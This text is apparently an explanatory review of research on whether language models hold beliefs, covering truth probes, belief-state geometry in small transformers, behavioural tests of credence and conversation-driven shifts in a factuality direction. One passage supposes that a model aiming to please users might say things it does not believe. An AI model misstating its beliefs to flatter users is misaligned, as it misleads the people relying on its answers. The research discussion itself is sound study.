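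Quattrociocchi and colleagues also hold that when a model writes "I'm not sure", the words do not reflect any internal signal of confidence. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, cites an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news outlets under identical conditions. The two groups often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to stay confident. This is good evidence that those models handled uncertainty badly. It doesn't show that they lacked an internal signal of confidence, because they might have had one and failed to use it when answering.

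### A world that can correct the speaker

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan makes an argument that doesn't depend on the random walk. He compares three prompts. One asks who the first person on the Moon was, one asks where Frodo Baggins returned after the ring was destroyed, and one is "Twinkle twinkle". To a human reader, the answers are a fact about the world, a fact about a novel and a line from a rhyme, but the model produces all three by the same operation. Knowing that "Burundi" is a likely continuation of a sentence about Rwanda's southern neighbour is therefore not the same as knowing where Burundi is.

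Shanahan argues that a bare language model cannot check anything against the world, so it cannot revise beliefs in light of evidence. He compares the model to an encyclopedia and concludes that its internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot be sensitive to truth.

That conclusion seems too strong. If France had moved its capital to Lyon in 1950, the training text would reflect the move and the model would answer "Lyon". The weights are therefore sensitive to the fact through the text, but only until training stops. If the capital moved tomorrow, the model would keep answering "Paris" until someone told it otherwise. A person cut off from the news would make the same mistake, but could go and check.

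*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) explains that Shanahan's earlier paper was about when the word "belief" is appropriate and was not meant to prove that models can never have beliefs. Shanahan considers it important that a speaker can go and look. The word fits best when, for example, somebody asks whether a pot is full of water, and another person walks over, looks inside and reports back. A simple chatbot can't do this, but the word needs fewer caveats as developers add vision, tools and a body. Vision alone may not be enough, since a system that reports a dog in a picture might be responding to the kennel rather than the dog.

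Most people have only read or heard that Paris is the capital of France. Shanahan's answer is that the requirement is a general ability to revise beliefs and doesn't apply to each belief separately. By that standard, coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, already have some of what the chatbot lacks. Whether a test passes doesn't depend on which outcome the model considered likely, and the agent can change its approach when one fails. The test results therefore correct the agent, although software is only a small part of the world.

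Goldstein and Levinstein consider the philosopher Grace Helton's related principle that a state is not a belief if it cannot change in response to strong evidence. Evidence in a prompt does not change the weights, so a model could pass Helton's test for its active judgments but fail it for its lasting beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. A very intelligent octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. One islander then invents a catapult and describes it. Sceptics say that the octopus cannot represent a catapult because it has never seen anything on the islands. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view on the case, but they point out that the octopus could form hypotheses about what sort of world would produce such messages, much as scientists infer things too small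 to see.

### How a state could be about Paris

Suppose a model enters an internal state when it processes "Paris is the capital of France". Something has to make this state about a city and not just some words. Philosophers have proposed several kinds of theory about what that is, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions of each.

**Informational theories.** A state represents what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. Fred Dretske's strict version says that a state S carries the information that p only if, given certain background conditions,

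P(p | S) = 1

Other versions require only that S make p more probable. Suppose a model reads many statements about capitals, half of them true, and S occurs with 95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. S then raises the probability that a statement is true from 0.5 to 0.95, so on these versions it carries information about truth. But S may carry just as much information about which statements are common in text. The statement that Paris is the capital of France is both true and common, so applying an informational theory to it can't settle the dispute. Australia would be a better test, because its capital is Canberra but people often think it is Sydney.

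According to **causal theories**, a state represents whatever causes it in the right way. This explains why a photograph shows one identical twin and not the other. No city acts directly on a language model, but the French government's presence in Paris led people to write articles about it, those articles shaped the weights, and the weights produce S in the model. Goldman accepted a chain of this kind as enough for someone to know when Lincoln was born, even if they have forgotten the encyclopedia they learned it from.

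A long causal chain leaves it unclear which link S represents, because the chain includes the word "Paris" as well as the city. Jerry Fodor's answer was that mistaken causes depend on the correct one. A painted mule can make someone think "zebra", but only because zebras do. Likewise, a sentence about Paris, Texas sets off S by mistake if it does so only because S is linked to the French city. Nobody has yet traced such dependencies for S, so Fodor's theory allows that the model represents the city but doesn't show that it does.

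Fodor also required a representation to have effects of its own, and the evidence for this is better. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, restoring certain activations restored the answer "Paris". Goldstein and Levinstein also report work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in which researchers traced the steps from prompt to answer. The same core features were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and separate circuitry selected the language at the end. These shared features are hard to explain if the model tracks only which words follow which within a language.

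**Structural theories.** A set of states represents a set of things if the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things, as on a map. Language models represent words as vectors, and in many cases

Paris − France ≈ Tokyo − Japan

The difference between the vectors seems to stand for the relation between a capital and its country, but it could instead stand for the relation between a country and its largest or best-known city, since Paris and Tokyo are both. Canberra, a capital that is neither, would again help to tell the two relations apart. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone doesn't determine what a state refers to, because different sets of things can have the same structure.

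However, a model can learn structure from text alone. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model, a few examples that matched names for shades of red to numerical colour codes. GPT-3 could then predict the codes for shades of blue, apparently because it had already learned how the colours relate to one another.

According to teleosemantic theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and its function depends on why a selection process kept it. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and evolution kept it because it helped toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects weights in a similar way, by keeping the changes that reduce prediction error. They think it doesn't matter to the theory that mutations are random and training updates are not.

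The sceptic's best reply is that training kept S because it helped to predict text, so perhaps its function is to track text. Goldstein and Levinstein would say that the model predicted the text by tracking the city. Which description is better depends on how widely the model uses S. If S improves predictions about embassies, train timetables and French elections, that supports the second description, because those texts share the city's role rather than their wording.

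### Whether the state guides action

Goldstein and Levinstein think that models represent the world but leave open whether models have beliefs, which also require stable dispositions to act. They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat, because a small change in the wording of a prompt can change what a model does. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a single model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. If a model answers "Paris" in one conversation and "Lyon" in another, the first reply implies that two agents disagree and the second that one agent may have lied, but the answers alone don't show which reply is correct.

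Coding agents make long plans and follow them, which looks more like acting on beliefs. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set these agents' goals, and that the agents they consider start each session with no memory of earlier ones.

### What the computer-checked proofs add

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities ran it through several independent checkers and certified it the next day. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) made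 fun of the phrase "stochastic parrots", which critics had used for language models since 2021.

Claude can't have recited this proof from its training data. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result "genuinely amazing" but stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Alpöge's account that he led them to the right setting and Claude then far outpaced him.

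Quattrociocchi and colleagues acknowledge that outside mechanisms can keep a model's output correct, and a proof checker is one such mechanism. But a checker only rejects invalid steps. If each of a thousand steps had ten valid continuations, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ valid paths, and almost none would lead to the theorem. Something else has to find a path that does, and Claude did much of that work. Before this proof, they had dismissed AI solutions to open problems as mostly recombinations of existing techniques, a view that is now harder to defend. They also said that similar outputs can come from different processes, and the proof does not refute that.

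Correct reasoning by a transformer doesn't refute the case that it tracks text and not truth, because the validity of an argument doesn't depend on what its words mean. Shanahan gives the example of Gilfred, who is a squirgle. If all squirgles are splonky, then Gilfred is splonky, and anyone can work this out without knowing what "squirgle" or "splonky" means. Shanahan allowed in 2022 that larger models might come to reason as accurately as a theorem prover. To trust one fully, people would have to place it inside a procedure that follows logic, or find such a procedure inside the model. Alpöge's proof has the first kind of guarantee. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the "fuzzy and statistical" model with the strictly literal checker, whose result doesn't depend on how Claude arrived at the steps.

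The Lean file also records reasons explicitly, much like the justifications in a truth maintenance system, so anyone can trace a result back to the results it depends on. But the file is outside the network. Researchers would have to examine and alter Claude's activations to find out whether it has an internal state that represents the Riemann hypothesis as true, and whether that state has any connection to the proof.

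## The case that predicting text produces implicit beliefs

People who think transformers have implicit beliefs agree with the sceptics that pre-training rewards only predicting text. But they argue that, because the text comes from people writing about the world, a model can predict it better by inferring who is writing and what is true.

### A speaker of unknown reliability

Suppose that a transcript records one speaker's statements. Half of all speakers are right 90% of the time and the other half only 50% of the time, and nothing in the transcript reveals which kind this is. The speaker's first three statements are true. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this is a reliable speaker is

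0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.5³) = 0.729 / 0.854 ≈ 0.85

The best forecast that the next statement is true averages over both kinds of speaker:

0.854 × 0.9 + 0.146 × 0.5 ≈ 0.84

A predictor that ignored the speaker's record would forecast 0.7 every time, and its average loss on the fourth statement would be about 0.08 bits higher. If the fourth statement is false, the chance that the speaker is reliable drops to 0.54, and the best forecast for the next statement drops to 0.72.

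A good predictor must therefore carry information about the source of the text. To track how reliable that source is, it also needs some way to tell true statements from false ones. A sceptic can accept this but say that the predictor only checks whether each statement agrees with most of its training text. Checking for truth and checking for agreement give different results only where most of the training text is wrong, as it may be about the capital of Australia.

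The predictor in this example doesn't need to store much. If *b* is the chance that the speaker is reliable, the forecast is 0.5 + 0.4*b*, so anyone who knows the forecast can work out *b*. A probe therefore could not distinguish a network that represented the speaker's reliability from one that represented only the forecast.

This changes if there is a third kind of speaker, who is right 70% of the time. A predictor that is certain it faces this kind gives the next statement a 0.7 chance of being true, and so does a predictor that is evenly split between the other two kinds. After one more true statement, the first predictor's forecast stays at 0.7, while the second's rises to 0.76. So to forecast later statements well, a predictor has to distinguish these two situations even while they call for the same forecast.

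### Belief states in small transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether trained transformers make such distinctions. They generated training data with hidden Markov models, processes that move among hidden states and emit a token at each step. The two-speaker example is a hidden Markov model whose hidden state, the kind of speaker, never changes. Shai and colleagues suggest thinking of the different users in a model's training data the same way.

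For each token *x*, a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability that the process, starting from a given state, emits *x* and moves to another given state. An observer who knows these matrices can hold a row of probabilities η, one for each hidden state, and update it after seeing *x*:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to one. In this literature η is a "belief state", a technical term that is weaker than belief in the functional sense because it doesn't require the system to act on η.

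One simple process outputs a 0, then a 1, then a random binary digit, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees a 1 should think there is a 2/3 chance that it is the fixed 1 and a 1/3 chance that it is the random digit. If the next digit is also a 1, the first must have been the fixed 1 and the second the random digit, so the digit after them is certain to be 0.

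The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one hidden state. The points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the tokens without ever showing it the hidden states. They then ran every possible input through it, recorded the 64 numbers in the final residual stream as a vector *a*, calculated the correct belief state *b* for that input, and fitted

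*b* ≈ *Wa* + *c*

The fractal appeared in a flat, two-dimensional slice of the residual stream. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the regression.

Mess3 has the same weakness as the two-speaker example, because the next-token forecast determines the belief state. The researchers therefore also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. This process has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token forecast. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token forecasts much less well (R²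 = 0.31). The network was keeping information that would help it predict only later tokens, as the three-speaker case requires.

However, no single layer held this second set of belief states. The regression worked only when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers, which makes it less clear that this is an explicit representation. The task also did not require the network to store belief states in a linear form, since a transformer built by hand solves it perfectly without doing so. Ordinary training does produce the linear form, but this is an empirical finding and does not follow from the theory.

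### How attention computes a belief state

In Bayesian updating, each belief state depends on the last, whereas attention handles all earlier positions at once. This causes no difficulty in the two-speaker example, because a network can add up the updates in any order. Each true statement adds log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59 to the log odds that the speaker is reliable, and each false one adds log(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.61.

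In Mess3 the hidden state keeps moving, so old tokens lose their value and a simple sum is no longer exact. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that a one-layer transformer starts with an approximation. It treats each token as if it were the only evidence and adds up the corrections:

estimate = P(S) + Σ [P(S | token) − P(S)]

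S is the current hidden state, and attention computes the sum over all the tokens so far. If *x* is the probability of moving from one hidden state to a particular other one, the theory predicts that attention to a token should shrink by a factor of 1 − 3*x* for each step back. At *x* = 0.15 that factor is 0.55, so a token five steps back gets about 5% as much weight as the current token. The attention patterns in the trained network fit this closely. The sum traces a different fractal from the correct one, and the feed-forward layer then bends it into roughly the right shape.

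The theory also made a riskier prediction, that a network with one attention head would perform worse when *x* is above 1/3. In this range the factor is negative, so a token's influence should switch sign at every step, but attention weights can't be negative. The one-head network did perform worse. With two heads, one supplied the positive contributions and the other the negative ones. This is good evidence about the mechanism, though only for small transformers and one family of processes.

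### From toy processes to language

The processes that Shai and colleagues used had at most five hidden states and three tokens. The hidden state of ordinary text would include the writer, the topic, the genre and much of the world. A full probability distribution over all that would not fit in a residual stream, so a language model would have to compress it. Researchers also cannot calculate the correct distribution to compare with the model's compressed version.

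*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) avoids the last problem by adding a hidden variable to realistic text. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight directions arranged in a ring, switching to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. A small transformer trained on this text tracked the hidden variable only partly. A linear probe reached an R² of 0.49 against the correct belief state and identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer. A control model, trained on text in which the directions switched in no particular order, still reached an R² of 0.41, so most of the result seems to come from recognising each direction and only a little from learning how the hidden variable moves.

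Compression may be possible if a network handles each hidden variable separately. Ten independent yes-or-no variables, for example, need only ten probabilities instead of a full joint distribution. According to Jerpelea, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found a similar separation in networks trained on several hidden processes at once, which kept a belief state for each process in its own set of directions, nearly perpendicular to the others.

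Large pretrained models can also form belief states for processes that first appear in a prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the belief states late in the sequence, with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced the belief state at the last ten positions with a different one, and the predictions shifted to fit the replacement. Inserting a random belief state instead did not shift the predictions in that direction. But a belief state includes the forecast for the next token, and Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that this part alone might explain the shift.

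A network can also predict well without a running belief state. Dai, Gao and colleagues (*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, 2026) compared 12 language models with several known algorithms on 75 hidden Markov models, and no algorithm matched the language models in every case. They also trained a one-layer transformer on a single process. It attended mainly to a few recent tokens, and its output weights almost equalled those of a predictor that uses only the last eight tokens.

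Such a shortcut works when old evidence soon becomes useless, but it would do badly with the speaker of unknown reliability. After twenty true statements in a row, the best forecast is 0.90, but a predictor limited to the last three statements would never forecast above 0.84. The pressure to track a source is therefore strongest when the source stays the same for a long time, as in a book or a long conversation.

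These experiments are good evidence that training a model to predict data can produce internal states that track the data's hidden causes. They don't show that a model tracks truth, because the hidden states of Mess3 are not propositions about anything outside the data.

### Why this is an empirical matter

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) argues that sceptics such as Shanahan confuse a system's goal with the means it uses to achieve it. An investor who cares only about profit still has beliefs about the companies she invests in, because those beliefs help her make money. Similarly, tracking truth could help a model predict tokens.

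Tracking the truth might not help a model predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann cite evolutionary models in which organisms do better by misperceiving what is at stake, and others in which learning about the environment brings no advantage. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter". This seems right, and the answer may vary by subject, because the truth affects what people write about some subjects more than others.

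### Four conditions for a belief-like state

To make this testable, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions on an internal state and the method used to decode it. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: The decoded beliefs should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. Researchers can test this with settled facts. For degrees of belief, they could describe an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, and check that the decoded probability of drawing purple is about 0.4.
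- Coherence: The decoded beliefs should fit together logically and survive rewording. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup". This test works even when nobody knows the answer. The probabilities that the Milky Way has an even and an odd number of stars should sum to one.
- Uniformity: One decoding method should work across subjects. Researchers can train a probe on statements about cities and try it on statements about plants.
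- Use: The model should rely on the state in the way one relies on a belief. The umbrella test from the first section checks for this.

No condition is enough by itself. Early truth probes were accurate on simple statements but failed on negated ones. Coherence isn't enough to identify truth, because other properties satisfy the same probability rules. For instance, the probability that a statement is true and widely believed, plus the probability that it is false or not widely believed, always equals one.

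Levinstein and Herrmann show why it matters whether a system uses information with the example of a man whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The man makes accurate forecasts by reversing whatever his uncle says, but his uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or invest according to them. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate answers from a network that doesn't use them.

The four conditions apply to beliefs at a single moment, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time. None of the conditions depends on where a belief came from, so a model could meet all four without any record of the sources of its beliefs or the reasons for them.

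### Predicting decisions from one degree of belief

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test for beliefs from a model's outputs alone. If a model has a degree of belief about some unknown, the same number should explain both what it says and what it chooses. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which condition in a social science experiment will produce the higher result.

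For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including a numerical probability, a practical decision and a series of bets. They assumed a single hidden degree of belief *z* for each case, between 0 and 1, and related each yes-or-no decision *j* to it by

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(*z*)

where logit(*z*) = log(*z*/(1 − *z*)) and βⱼ is positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would manage 50%. Weaker models did much worse. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

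Some of the questions presented the same choice in different words. A bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise is worth taking when the probability of disease, *p*, satisfies 2*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above 1/3. To set the same threshold, the researchers could also tell the model to act above a probability of 33%, or say that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often applied different thresholds to these equivalent choices, while the strongest model mostly applied the same one.

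Smolin and Wilder also asked whether the belief belongs to the model or to a particular conversation. They had two models reason about the same case several times, then sampled several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This supports the distinction between a model's lasting beliefs and its active judgments.

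The study is strong evidence that the best models act as if they had degrees of belief, at least about one-off, yes-or-no questions. It doesn't locate a corresponding state inside the model, and Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that this is belief. It also doesn't show where a degree of belief came from, because *z* is a single number, like the 8/11 in the example of Alice and Bob.

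### Logging thoughts, reasons and mechanisms

Chalmers proposes thought logging, which would infer an AI's goals and judgments from the computational facts about it and relevant facts about its surroundings. In his small example, a chess program's log lists the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A complete log is impossible, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so he suggests restricting the log to active judgments or to the most significant attitudes.

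Reason logging would add links from earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped to produce. Mechanism logging would add the internal parts responsible for each attitude. For the speaker of unknown reliability, the three together might look like this:

| Log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Thought | The speaker is reliable (0.85). The next statement will be true (0.84). |
| Reason | The second judgment rests on the first, which rests on three true statements. |
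| Mechanism | Certain attention heads collected the evidence from those statements. |

The reason log resembles the justifications in a truth maintenance system, which the system uses to determine its beliefs. The log instead describes, from outside, what influenced a model that may have no such records. If a model's conclusions don't depend on the reasons it gives, an accurate log would show that.

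Current methods are far from this. Most probes test one proposition that researchers choose in advance, so they can't discover an unexpected belief. Chalmers describes a partial solution by Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to find which name went with which country. Together the probes could identify propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" without a separate probe for each one.

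### Where the three views disagree

Three views lead to different expectations on four questions: that good models need explicit records, that transformers track only text, and that transformers have implicit beliefs.

| Question | Explicit records are needed | Models track only text | Models have implicit beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a consistent mark of truth? | Perhaps in familiar cases, but it will break down in new ones. | No. Probes find wording or popularity. | Yes, wherever truth helps to predict text, and changing it changes what the model does. |
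| Do models track sources in their context? | Not dependably, especially with many sources or unfamiliar ones. | Only through surface cues such as names and formatting. | Yes, because knowing the source improves predictions. |
| Do the weights record how the model learned a fact? | Not in a form the model can use, so designers must add a record. | No. Training leaves only patterns of wording. | Only where that history helps to predict text. |
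| Do beliefs follow their reasons? | Often not. Conclusions will outlast their support. | Only where the training text contains similar retractions. | Largely, for reasons in the prompt, and less so for beliefs in the weights. |

The three views differ least about whether a model's weights record where its beliefs came from. When a model has learned a fact from thousands of documents, storing which ones does little to improve its predictions, so even proponents of implicit beliefs should expect only traces of that history. A detailed, usable record would be surprising on all three views. They differ most about how a model treats reasons given in the prompt, which researchers can test by withdrawing the reasons for a claim and checking whether the model still relies on it.

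## Whether models mark statements as true in a consistent way

On one of the three views, truth probes will find only wording or popularity. On another, they will find a mark of truth that works across subjects, and on the third, they will find a mark that fails in unfamiliar cases.

Most of the experiments use a linear probe of the form

P(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

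As before, *w* is the truth direction. The vector *h* is the model's activation at a statement's last token, *μ* is the average *h* over the training statements, and σ turns the score into a probability. The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUROC near 0 means the probe almost always ranks the false statement higher.

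### Early truth probes

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for truth without using any labels. Their method takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe *p* to minimise

(1 − *p*(x⁺) − *p*(x⁻))² + min(*p*(x⁺), *p*(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities sum to one, and the second is small when one of them is close to zero. The probes often classified more than 80% of examples correctly. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell instead trained small neural networks on a model's activations for statements labeled true or false. The statements covered five subjects, such as animals and inventions, and the networks classified statements about a sixth subject fairly well.

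Levinstein and Herrmann then tried both methods on simple negations, using Meta's LLaMA model. Probes on the last layer classified 83% of scientific facts correctly but only 41% of their negations, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negations to only 53%. In the method without labels, a probe can bring both terms of the formula to zero by giving 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to every negated one, whatever the sentences say. The last-layer probes came close to this, averaging 0.968 on affirmative sentences and 0.035 on negated ones, although only about half of the affirmative sentences were true.

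Later in 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported truth directions that carried over from one subject to another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with those of a classifier that uses only the words of each statement. When the training statements compared numbers and the test statements translated Spanish words into English, the word classifier scored 0.49. Probes on models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters both scored 0.97, so wording can't explain their success. The probes did much worse when they were trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements. The word classifier got every one of these wrong, presumably because the numbers that make one comparison true make the other false. The smaller model's probe scored 0.07, and the larger model's scored 0.55, which is about chance.

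In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation for the trouble with negation. As *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) recounts, they found that truth takes up two dimensions. True statements separate from false ones along one direction whether or not they contain "not", while the separation along the other reverses when a statement is negative.

### Why training could produce a truth direction

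A truth direction would help a model predict text if false statements tend to appear near other false statements. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) explains how a very small transformer could use this pattern.

Each of their training examples contains two facts, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability ρ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that can tell from the first pair which sort of example it is reading can predict the last answer better. If there are many possible answers, the average saving in bits approaches

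H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when half the examples are true, and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The network gets this saving by recalling the answer it has memorised and comparing it with the stated one. Ignoring the exact coefficients, attention adds two things to the residual stream:

- From "France": (Paris, as an answer) − (France, as a subject)
- From the stated answer: (the subject it belongs to) − (the stated answer)

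If the stated answer is "Paris", the vectors cancel. If it is "Rome", the sum is Paris − Rome + Italy − France, which has length 2 if the four vectors are perpendicular and each has length 1. The network then normalises the residual stream, rescaling the whole vector to a fixed length. After a false pair, the leftover vectors take up part of that length, so the signal for the next answer is weaker and the network is less confident. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation, no linear probe could separate true from false at the position of the stated answer.

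When 99% of the training examples were true, the network memorised the correct answers within the first 1,000 batches, but a truth direction appeared only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. It never appeared when the training data contained no false examples.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model, on sentences about which languages people speak. Starting the prompt with two false sentences made the correct answer 4.55 times less probable than starting it with two true ones. The researchers then added the difference between the average activations for true and for false sentences to one of the model's layers, which made the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences. This is evidence that the model uses this direction as well as containing it, and it favours the view that models have implicit beliefs.

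But in the small network, "true" means whatever the training data usually pairs with a subject. If most of that data gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the network would mark Sydney as true. The evidence that false claims cluster in real text is also weak. It comes from a collection of news articles in which 2.1% of events are labeled "certainly false", and two events from the same article both have this label about twice as often as expected by chance. The label applies to events that an article presents as not having happened, so an accurate report that a minister did not resign would contain a "certainly false" event.

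### Facts, counting and arithmetic

A consistent mark of truth should also work for statements whose truth has to be worked out. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) tested this with nine tasks.

| Task | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| F0: one fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1: one negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
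| F2: two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3: counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4: counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| F5: two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany and 1 is in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. |
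| A1: one operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2: two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3: three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

They used two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and two Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion, and trained a separate probe for each task at every layer. The figures below are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which has 32 layers.

From layer 4 on, the probe for F0 was almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. Between layers 4 and 10, though, it had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated statements of F1, meaning it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. This is as one would expect if the probe had learned to detect whether a city and a country go together. Such a probe would mark "Paris is not in Australia" as false because "Paris" and "Australia" don't go together. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe, trained only on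 F0, handled negated statements well.

Poulis and colleagues measured this change across layers. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with "not" accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the direction that ignores "not" for about 10%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had looked, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, the direction that ignores "not" accounted for more. Bürger's two dimensions therefore seem to show a model partway through computing whether the statement is true. The early layers fit the view that models track which words go together, but the middle layers don't, because by then the network has combined the word association with the "not" and correctly classified the statement.

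Multi-step tasks gave much weaker results. F3 was easy, probably because a model can check whether both cities are in France without counting, but performance dropped once the list had three cities. On F4, a probe trained on the same task reached an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on F3 reached only 0.57. Probes for arithmetic became accurate only in later layers, and a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. However, a probe trained at layer 25 on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three tasks about where cities are. Shared wording or popularity seems unlikely to explain that result, since sums have little of either in common with statements about Paris.

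Truth directions also depend on the instructions in the prompt. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for F0 to F2 became almost perpendicular to those found without instructions. With instructions that asked about correctness, probes trained on one-step sums scored 1.0 on those tasks and probes trained on two-step sums scored 0.96. Replacing the question with a meaningless phrase changed the directions less and didn't bring the same improvement. Perhaps the model more fully determines whether a statement is true when it has to give an answer next.

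These results mostly fit the prediction that a mark of truth will work in familiar cases and fail in new ones. They are weaker evidence than they look, because Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer the harder questions. A person who can't work out (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) in their head has no belief about the result, and the same may be true of a model. The models are also small by the standards of late 2026. The counting task is better evidence, because a probe could recover much of the information, but not along the direction that worked for two cities.

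### When the mark flips during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a factuality direction to yes-or-no questions with settled answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They gave Gemma 3 27B each question with "Yes" and then with "No" as the answer, and recorded the activations at that word. They summarised how well the direction worked with a margin:

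margin = Σ [score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer)]

A negative margin means that the model's activations now place the wrong answers on the factual side.

Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving it a couple of examples made the margin negative. This suggested that the direction marked the answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers fitted a new direction on both ordinary and opposite-day examples. The new direction marked the factual answer in both situations.

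They then replayed two conversations to the model as though it had taken part in them. In one, a language model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The margin for general science questions stayed positive, but for questions on the topic of the conversation it became negative, even along the improved direction. The model's answers changed too:

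| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts (consciousness conversation) | 99% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| General facts (chakra conversation) | 99% | 95% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

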